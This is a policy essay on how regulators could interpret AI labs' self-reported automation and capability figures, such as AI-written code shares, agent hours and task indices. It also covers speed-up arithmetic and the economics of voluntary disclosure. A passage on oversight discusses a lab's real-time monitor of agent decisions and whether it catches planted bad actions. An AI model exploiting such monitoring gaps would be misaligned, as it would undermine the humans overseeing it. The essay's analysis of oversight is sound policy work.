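# How regulators should treat AI labs' self-reported automation and capability figures

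## Automation and capability figures, and what a regulator could use them for

AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have begun to publish figures about their own research. Some describe how much of the work AI now does, such as the share of new code it writes. Others describe how fast a lab's models are improving. Governments care about both because a lab that uses AI for most of its AI development might move faster than public bodies can follow. Each lab decides what to count, over what period, and which results to release, and outsiders can rarely check the figures.

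Regulators have few sources of information on automation and capabilities other than the labs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with lab staff, officials and academics. It concludes that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by the companies. In the United States, labs have no duty to disclose most of the relevant information, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress. Britain's government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a lab to share a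 model and relies on the labs' goodwill.

### AI research automation, and why governments want warning of it

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development that people used to do. This includes thinking up and ranking ideas, coding and running experiments, and interpreting the results. AISI's November 2026 *Technical primer* describes automation that is still partial. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

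The concern is a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces even more capable AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable successors. In its full form, it involves no human work.

Participants in the Georgetown workshop saw two dangers in growing automation: people would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results. On the second danger, AISI says that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and build and test safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments might then fail to recognise a new threat, in weapons or cyberattacks for example, until it was too late to defend against it.

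Release dates give little protection here because labs often use a new model for their own research before they sell it, as Toner and colleagues found. The most capable model may therefore be one that no customer has seen. It may also have fewer safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Workshop participants were most troubled by the case in which research speeds up enormously in secret and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

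People disagree about whether anything like that will happen. Some of the workshop's participants expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, others expected an early plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence for the other's view. For example, one observer saw a bottleneck where another saw a software problem that someone would soon fix. So a regulator should not expect a figure to settle the disagreement, though it might show how far automation has gone and how fast models are improving now.

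### The families of figures

An automation figure is any number a lab reports about how much of its research AI does or speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects, and warns that none of them works well alone. The figures that matter most to a regulator fall into six groups.

The simplest figure is the share of code that AI writes, which Google's parent company has put at half of new code. A lab can calculate this from its logs. But *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that this share is hard to convert into an estimate of productivity, since people may spend much of the time they save working out what to tell the AI.

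Output per engineer is a related measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what could inflate that number. AI may use more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Because AI makes code easier to produce, people also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. On the other hand, Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few salespeople who tried programming would lower the average.

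Agent working time is either the number of hours AI agents spend on research or how long an agent runs before a person steps in. A lab might report that its agents worked 200,000 hours last month. An agent can add hours by working slowly or repeating a failed approach, so the figure measures activity rather than progress. It is easy to confuse with METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need for them.

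Staff speed-up estimates come from surveys in which, for example, the median employee might say that AI makes them four times as productive. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, because a person can finish tasks much faster without producing much more that anyone wanted. For this reason, METR (2026), in a survey of AI use, asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report of February 2026, it gave the company's staff survey little weight, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

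A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Its growth shows the pace of improvement. For example, a lab might report that its index rose 12 points this year and 6 the year before. The choice of tests and models affects how fast the index rises. Fist and colleagues observe that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent models on a steeper trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

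The last group of figures measures human review, such as the share of AI-written code that a person reads before it is used. These figures are more relevant to control than to pace. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A falling review rate is ambiguous on its own, because the AI may be making fewer mistakes or staff may have stopped checking. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people checked it.

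A lab can mislead without saying anything false, because it has many measures to choose from. It can publish true but favourable figures and leave out the rest, which is called selective reporting. Chan and colleagues expect this even of ordinary benchmark results. A lab can get much the same effect by moving the reporting boundary, which is the set of teams, models, code and activities that a figure covers. For example, AI may write 95% of the code for a lab's internal dashboards but far less of the code that trains its models. A reporting standard would take these choices away from the lab by setting common rules on what is counted, how, over what period and by whom.

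### Speed-up and acceleration

Speed-up is how much faster staff do their work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster a lab's models improve than in an earlier reference period. The two can differ widely, mainly because research also needs computing power.

Suppose a lab improves its models through experiments, each with a ten-day cycle. Researchers spend four days writing code, wait five days while the experiment runs on scarce chips, and take one day to decide what to try next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a day instead of four. The cycle then takes 6.5 days, so the lab runs experiments about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the cycle would still take six days, and the lab would run experiments only about 1.7 times as fast.

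The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer science. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 8, the overall speedup is about 1.54.

This hypothetical lab could truthfully report that coding is 8 times as fast, that its staff's own work is 3.3 times as fast (what took five days of labour now takes one and a half), or that its research cycle is 1.5 times as fast. Only the last figure comes close to measuring how much AI progress has accelerated, and only if each experiment still improves the models as much as it used to.

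Real research is less rigid than the example, because people with more time can choose better experiments, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Redwood Research allows for this with a formula in which research progress equals the staff speed-up to the power 0.55, times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, a fourfold staff speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast. On this estimate, research accounts for perhaps two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance does not change, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa starts instead from the eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else has become faster, the staff speed-up is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Under the same formula, research is then about 1.8 times as fast.

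These constants are guesses, as Redwood Research admits. It considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those two values, its formula gives overall progress either 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast for the same fourfold speed-up. A rule that applied when progress doubled in speed would cover the lab only at the higher figure, and a regulator could not determine from the staff survey which figure was right.

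A particular difficulty with acceleration is identifying its cause. A lab's models may improve faster because it bought more chips or hired more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, METR also had to work out how much of the change came from AI.

### What a regulator could do with a figure

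How good a figure has to be depends on what a regulator uses it for. The standard is lowest for informing the public. A rough number is useful if the lab states plainly what it counts, and an error does limited harm if the lab corrects it soon. Fist and colleagues want labs to publish many such measures so that outside experts can model the trend.

A figure can also prompt an inquiry, in which the regulator asks for records or sends someone to look. Some false alarms are tolerable, since they take up only a few weeks of the regulator's and the lab's time, and missing a real problem is worse. The figure's definition has to stay the same from quarter to quarter, or a lab could avoid questions by changing it. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with nearly the same access to a lab's internal data and staff as an employee, might conduct the inquiry.

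The most demanding use of these figures is to impose a duty automatically. A trigger is a rule that imposes a defined consequence when a reported figure passes a set value, called the threshold. Fist and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which the government identifies the automated research that poses severe risks and sets thresholds for it. In their sketch, once a lab exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and computing power towards spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may also have to consider requiring a minimum of human involvement.

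Once a duty depends on a figure, a lab close to the threshold has a reason to contest every choice behind that figure. Two competent people working from the same records would therefore have to agree on whether the lab had crossed the threshold, which is a hard standard to meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but went no further than "plausible" on whether the company's models had crossed its own early-warning threshold. An answer like that gives a regulator ample reason to open an inquiry, but it is a weak basis for an automatic duty.

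The usual remedy for doubt about a company's numbers is assurance, an independent party's opinion on whether a reported figure is right. "Limited" assurance involves less checking than "reasonable" assurance. It may be enough for a figure used only to open an inquiry, but there is a strong case for reasonable assurance when a figure is used as a trigger.

Fist and colleagues oppose a legal mandate to disclose these metrics, and would reserve compulsory disclosure for matters such as risk management and incidents. This is in tension with their thresholds, because a lab that publishes voluntarily can stop as it nears one. The government would then need to get the number some other way, perhaps through the officials they would like to station inside the labs.

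### The comparison with sustainability and safety reporting

AI labs haven't published such figures for long enough to show how far their reports can be trusted. Companies in other industries have reported on their own emissions, labour conditions and accidents for decades, and their situation is similar in the ways that matter most. In both cases, the company measures itself, readers cannot check the figures in person, and the company has an incentive to report good results because they help its reputation and bad ones may bring regulation. Because so many firms in other industries have reported for so long, researchers can compare what companies wrote with what they did, and see what changed when disclosure became compulsory or an auditor got involved.

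AI labs' incentives to skew their figures are less predictable than manufacturers'. A manufacturer nearly always wants its emissions to look low, but a lab may want automation to look high to customers and recruits, and low to a regulator. Chan and colleagues note that strong results serve as marketing, while evidence that AI outperforms human teams could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control.

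These measures also go out of date much faster than emissions measures, because a benchmark stops being informative once models score near the top of it, while a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity every year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. An emissions standard could reasonably fix its tests for five years, but a capability standard that did so would probably measure very little by the end.

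There are also very few frontier labs. Studies of sustainability reports can use large samples and compare a company with its peers, which is hardly possible with a handful of firms. Having so few labs makes confidentiality weaker too. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps combine them into industry-wide totals, but if only three labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the sum of the other two.

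Secrecy is the most serious difference. A rival gains little from learning how much carbon a factory emits, but it could gain a lot from learning how a lab made its research faster. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the material could speed up other developers, so readers received the conclusions without most of what supported them. Fist and colleagues regard such concerns as manageable, since the leading companies probably know most industry-level facts already. That may well be true of headline figures, but the evidence needed to check those figures is more revealing than the figures themselves.

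## What the labs have published, and how far the figures compare

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures on AI's part in their own work. Anthropic counted lines of code and, later, research tasks. OpenAI counted agents' hours, spending and experiments. Google gave a share of code for the whole company and, separately, a judgement on whether its AI research had accelerated. A regulator could not rank the three labs from these figures, because even where two labs measured something similar, they differed in what they included.

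### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a higher number, 90% or more. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that their estimate also includes scripts and experimental code. It adds that the measured 80% may be too low, because the system that traces who wrote each line has gaps and some of the lines it does not credit to Claude came from other software rather than from people. This is a good method note because it gives the unit, which code is counted and the likely direction of the error. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude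 now writes over 90% of its code*, used the leaders' estimate instead of the measured figure.

Google's figure covers a much wider range of work. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both percentages cover Google as a whole, and most of what Google builds is not AI research. So the five-point gap between Google and Anthropic is not evidence of which has automated more of its research.

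In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). This figure and the 75% can both be true. If an engineer tells an agent what to build, corrects it twice and approves the result, AI has written every line but a person has still steered the change. A regulator worried about people losing control of the research would learn more from the 88%.

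An earlier version of Anthropic's 90% claim shows how much the figure depends on which code is counted. In March 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, though not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim using a definition that covered merged code of the kind that employees write or might have written. The definition left out one-off scripts and anything that models generate during their own training. On that basis, Redwood Research put AI's share at around half across the company, with only a minority of teams near 90%. If one counted every script that was at all useful, the share was probably closer to 90% than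 to 50%.

Anyone can repeat much of this check. Redwood Research collected Amodei's public statements, worked out what each could mean and showed that he had qualified the claim almost as soon as he made it. The estimate of one half is harder to verify because it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. An outsider with only public evidence could have shown that the claim was ambiguous but could not have found the true share. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more formal document and to specify what it included, which the footnote of June 2026 roughly does.

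The choice of denominator can matter even more than the choice of which code to include. Suppose a lab merges 1,000 changes in a month. AI wrote 400 of them, averaging 1,350 lines each, and people wrote the other 600, averaging 100 lines. AI therefore wrote 40% of the changes but 90% of the lines (540,000 of 600,000). The lab also finished 200 research tasks, many of which involved little or no code, such as choosing the next experiment or working out why a result looked odd. AI carried out 20 of these tasks, or 10%, with people only supervising.

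The lab's "AI share" is 90% by lines, 40% by merged changes and 10% by tasks. The next month, staff use AI to write a large batch of automated tests, which adds 100 changes and 400,000 lines, while the mix of tasks stays the same. The share rises to 94% by lines and 45% by changes, but remains 10% by tasks. A rule with a 50% threshold would have applied to this lab in both months if it counted lines, and in neither if it counted changes or tasks.

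### Output, agent hours and spending

Anthropic's other well-known figure is the eightfold rise in code per engineer. The body of *When AI builds itself* compares the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, but the introduction compares the average engineer with 2021–2025. Output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines should give different answers. If an engineer merged one unit of code a day in each year to 2024, two in 2025 and eight in the second quarter of 2026, output would be 8 times the 2024 level but only 6.7 times the average for 2021–2025. The discrepancy is probably an editing slip and hardly matters to a general reader, but under a rule with a threshold of seven, the choice of baseline could decide whether a lab crossed it. Anthropic does warn that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

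OpenAI, which wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards RSI in public, bases its own figure on the time agents spend working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than people's working time. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so the ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). That time is spread across many agents running at once, so no single AI is doing three days of research in a day.

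It is less clear which agents OpenAI counted. eWeek reports that the total includes subagents, agents that other agents start. OpenAI says this only about a different measure, the number of agents that researchers run at the same time. The difference could be large. If an agent starts five subagents and all six run for an hour, the total is six hours with subagents and one hour without them. Two days after disclosing the 3.1 figure in its research post, OpenAI used it as a sales argument in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what AI makes worthwhile for businesses.

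OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices it charges outside customers, so a price cut would lower them even if nobody changed how they worked. The figures are so far apart that a few heavy users could pull the mean far above the median. A lab that switched from reporting the median to reporting the mean could therefore show a jump without any change in its research.

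In August, the number of experiments per person reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This figure covers only "active experimenters", which leaves out staff who ran no experiments. For most of its other measures, OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI says that its computing power also grew a lot over the period, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

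A figure that covers only some of a lab's models could mislead a regulator, as an episode in the same post shows. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator who saw only the figure for Astra-class models could have concluded that OpenAI had more than halved its reinforcement learning, when the total had barely changed.

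### Shares of tasks, and how often agents succeed

In September 2026 Anthropic switched from measuring lines of code to measuring tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. To measure AI's share of the research, the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it. Epoch AI devised the grading scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

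By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. Anthropic could therefore truthfully have announced 0%, 26% or over 90% from the same data. Campbell (2026) used the middle figure in the headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A task index is closer to what a regulator wants than a count of lines of code, but it depends on how finely the lab divides its work into tasks, and in this case Anthropic's own model did the grading.

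OpenAI used a different Epoch AI tool, a list of six phases of research from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It sorted the text its agents produced into these phases and found that use had grown in all of them since January, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Both labs deserve credit for adopting outside definitions, but their results are still not comparable because Anthropic graded how independently AI worked, while OpenAI classified what AI worked on.

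Both labs also measured how often agents succeed, but they defined success differently. At Anthropic, the success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI judge counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. OpenAI also used an AI classifier and found rising success rates from January to July, but over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A session in which a researcher steps in once to fix a mistake could therefore count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic.

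OpenAI also leaves sessions with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. Suppose 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear. The success rate is 75% without the unclear sessions and 60% with them. OpenAI discloses the exclusion, so a reader knows to ask how many sessions it removed.

Another of Anthropic's footnotes contains the most instructive unfavourable result. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the best model in the test, 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic stated that it had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred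 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the models would win about 42% of the time overall. Anthropic was not obliged to run or publish the second test, but readers who skip the footnote will see only the 64%.

To interpret figures on oversight, a regulator would also need to know what share of deliberately planted bad actions the monitors catch. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. The rate could be that low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and human reviewers see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

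### Google's two accounts of its own progress

Of the three labs, only Google has made statements about pace that seem to contradict each other. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, with people still involved. According to Decrypt, Google's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. The new model, Argon, scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

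By contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited self-improvement with the faster launch schedule (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

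Much of the conflict comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In Faisal's account, it meant that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, while people oversee the work. This is close to the partial automation Google had described in October.

AI may also be contributing a lot even when a lab's pace is steady, because improvements may get harder to find as a field matures. Suppose a lab's index rises by 10 points in each of two years, but would have risen by only 6 in the second year without AI. AI then accounts for 4 of that year's 10 points, which is surely a major factor, though the lab has not accelerated. More frequent releases don't imply faster improvement either. The four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can spread one advance over several products.

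The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the cause. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the series of releases that includes Argon, but in October the lab had attributed Argon's strong score to computing power and investment. Several causes may have contributed, but the company gave the less alarming explanation in a safety document and the more impressive one in the press. Neither public statement would be enough for a regulator to act on, but a regulator could make progress on the question by asking for the index score of each of the four models and the computing power that went into it.

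### What is missing

The table sets out four things that a regulator would need before comparing the labs.

| Missing | What the labs have published so far |
|---|---|
| A common denominator | Anthropic divides by merged lines or by tasks, OpenAI by human workdays or by staff, and Google by new code or by code changes. |
| Earlier values on the same definition | Anthropic charts code per engineer back to 2021, but its task index compares only February and August 2026 in IT之家's account. OpenAI's record of experiments starts in January 2025. For its share of new code, Google gave one earlier value. |
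| Unfavourable measures | Anthropic reported one weak result in a footnote and OpenAI reported how often people had to intervene. Neither gave the time that staff lose to failed agent work. |
| Outside checks | METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence. Google has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none in its assessment of AI research. |

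Anthropic plans to fill part of the last gap by giving evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators' duties would include monitoring Anthropic's new metrics. OpenAI described its September figures as preliminary and published its methods partly to help the field move towards shared measurement standards.

These documents go against a wider trend towards secrecy. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes in method, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training computing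 power, and how people use the finished models. Secrecy about computing power is the most damaging to automation figures, because it hides how much of a lab's progress came from extra chips.

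## Theory: when a company's own report can be believed

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when an audience can trust what a company reports about itself. They first found that, under certain conditions, a company free to choose what it publishes will publish everything, including the bad news. Later models dropped those conditions one at a time, and AI labs meet few of them.

### The unravelling argument

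Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) set out the argument economists now call unravelling. Grossman wrote about sellers and buyers, while Milgrom also had in mind a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

Suppose five labs each know what share of their AI-written code a person reviews. The shares are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Every lab wants to look careful. A lab may stay silent but cannot lie, because the regulator can check any number it gives. The regulator knows the five values but not which lab has which.

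If all five labs stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average, 60%, for each of them. The labs at 80% and 100% look better if they publish, so they do. The three silent labs now average 40%, so the lab at 60% publishes too. The remaining two average 30%, so the lab at 40% also publishes. Only the lab at 20% is still silent, so the regulator knows its share as well.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller who says a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Likewise, a lab that says people review "more than half" of its AI-written code should expect readers to assume the figure is barely above half. Readers can draw this conclusion without any past experience with the company, as long as they know what it wants them to believe.

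Grossman concluded that the law need not require disclosure when it is free and anyone can check it. He urged "extreme caution" about extending that conclusion to costly disclosure.

### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure can hurt a company by helping its competitors. Verrecchia (1983) showed that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms publish only results above a certain level, and that this level rises with the cost (summarised in Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose labs' review rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and publishing hurts a lab as much as looking 10 points worse. Labs below 20% then stay silent. A lab at exactly 20% gains nothing by publishing, because the 10-point harm leaves it no better off than if it were taken for an average silent lab, at 10%. If the harm doubles to 20 points, labs below 40% stay silent. Silent labs still have lower rates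 on average, but silence no longer distinguishes a lab at 39% from one at 5%.

The cost may also fall with time. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu suggests that companies that report some numbers late may be waiting until the information is less useful to rivals.

Even without such a cost, managers may keep quiet about information that would move the share price. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) gives one reason, which is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has the information. Suppose that three labs in four have measured their review rate and the rest have not. Labs that have measured it will stay silent if the result is below about 33%. Half of the silent labs are then hiding a poor result (17% on average) and half don't know their rate (50% on average), so the regulator's best guess for a silent lab is 33%. If 96% of labs had measured their rate,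 only those below about 17% would hide it.

A company's report is hardest to believe when nobody can check it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still give a listener rough information if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose that a lab always wants the regulator to believe a review rate 10 percentage points above the true one. The lab can then credibly convey only whether its rate is below or above 30%. On any finer scale, some labs would gain by reporting a step above their true one, so the regulator would stop believing them. If the lab wants the regulator to overestimate the rate by 25 points or more, its reports carry no information.

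### Which conditions hold for AI labs

Most published automation figures are currently close to cheap talk. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. A lab's statement that AI makes its staff four times as productive has the same weakness. An auditor could verify the share of merged code that AI writes by recalculating it from the logs, but outsiders rarely have access to them. A false statement still carries some risk, because an employee might leak the truth or an investor might sue.

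The need to protect trade secrets is a real obstacle to publishing the evidence behind the figures, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show, but it is less of an obstacle to publishing the headline figures. A lab with something to hide can also claim to be protecting trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true.

Whether Dye's problem applies depends on the figure. Labs keep records of their code and computing power, so they cannot credibly claim not to know about either. But outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has ever added up the hours its staff lose to failed agent work. Milgrom is explicit that full disclosure depends on the audience being able to detect withholding, which in effect means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

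Milgrom also considered an audience that can absorb only a few facts. The company then reports its most favourable ones, and a sensible reader assumes that everything it left out is no better than the worst fact it reported. This describes a lab's press release fairly well, because a lab can choose from many measures.

The audience must also know what to ask about. Grossman thought that a legal duty to disclose was most useful when buyers did not know what to ask. Regulators are often in that position because the labs invent many of the measures themselves. The audience must also be free to act on suspicion. A shopper can refuse to buy, but a regulator usually needs evidence before it restricts a company, so it may be unable to treat silence as proof of the worst.

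### When the threat of an audit makes companies say less

An obvious remedy for selective reporting is to punish it. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) use the title term for selective reporting of environmental information, and they model what happens when an activist group punishes companies for it. One of their examples is a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships.

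In their model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The manager may not know the results yet. He can publish or withhold what he knows, but cannot lie. If he publishes a success and says nothing about the other activity, the activist investigates, and with some probability finds a hidden failure and punishes the company. The activist punishes only this kind of selective claim, so a company that publishes nothing is safe.

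The interesting case is when a manager knows of one success and one failure. Suppose investors value a success at 10 and a failure at 0, managers have a 50% chance of knowing each result, and the expected penalty for selective reporting (the chance of punishment times its size) is 10. The table shows each company's value to investors, minus any expected penalty, under each choice. Investors put the chance of success in each activity at 80% for the company with a good reputation and 30% for the company with a poor one.

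| What the manager publishes | Good reputation | Poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 |
| Only the success | 8 | 3 |
| Nothing | about 12.7 | about 3.5 |

Without the penalty, both companies would publish only the success. With it, the company with the poor reputation publishes everything, because investors already expect failures and the success is welcome news. The company with the good reputation publishes nothing, because investors assume it probably has no results yet and still think well of it. Lyon and Maxwell therefore warn that an activist who wants more disclosure may get less.

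What a company discloses depends heavily on how well it knows its own performance. If managers had a 90% chance of knowing each result, investors would read silence as concealment, and the well-regarded company would publish both results too. But Lyon and Maxwell found that companies in their model have no incentive to install better measurement systems, because a company known to measure its performance can't use ignorance as an excuse for silence. A lab could likewise prefer not to find out how often its agents introduce serious bugs.

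If a regulator punished selective claims but left reporting voluntary, labs might also go silent, most likely those with good reputations and patchy measurements. Unlike the activist in the model, a regulator can avoid this by requiring labs to both measure and report.

### What makes honest reporting pay

Once a report is compulsory, the remaining danger is that it is false. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have done some harm and can either report it and pay a fixed sum, or keep quiet and risk an inspection. They report it only if

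*r* ≤ *p* × *s*,

where *r* is the sum they pay after an honest report, *p* is the chance of an inspection, and *s* is the penalty if the inspection exposes them. Inspections sometimes miss the truth. If they do so with probability *q*, the right-hand side becomes *p* × (1 − *q*) × *s*.

For a lab whose figure is above a trigger's threshold, *r* is the cost of whatever the trigger imposes. Suppose the trigger delays a new model, which costs the lab $200 million, and the regulator audits one report in ten. Even if every audit finds the truth, the penalty has to be at least $2 billion to deter a false report. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

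| Cost of an honest report | Chance of an audit | Chance that an audit exposes a false figure | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 100% | $2 billion |
| $200 million | 10% | 50% | $4 billion |
| $200 million | 100% | 50% | $400 million |
| $2 million | 10% | 50% | $40 million |

In the last row, the trigger only opens an inquiry, which takes some of the lab's staff time. Mild consequences are much easier to enforce, which is a good reason to make an inquiry the first consequence of a high figure.

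Random audits make sense for taxpayers or factories because no agency could inspect them all, but there are so few frontier labs that a regulator could audit every one each year. The more likely weakness is that an audit would fail to expose a false figure. If the definition of "AI-written" is vague, an auditor may be unable to show that any number is false, and then no penalty, however large, would deter false reporting.

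Penalties are also limited. In Kaplow and Shavell's model the limit is the wrongdoer's wealth, but a law may set a much lower one. If the law caps fines at $10 million, a lab that would gain $200 million from a false report still profits from it, even if an audit is certain to catch it. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the threat of prison for false reporting can deter it just as well with fewer inspections, and that nobody has to serve the sentence if the threat works.

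Heavy penalties are risky when auditors make mistakes. Suppose the regulator audits every lab, the penalty is $400 million, and an audit wrongly finds an honest report false 5% of the time. Each honest lab then faces an expected cost of $20 million. Kaplow and Shavell accept that lower penalties may be better in such cases, at least if the people bearing the risk dislike it. Clear definitions also help, because they make auditors less likely to reject honest reports or accept false ones.

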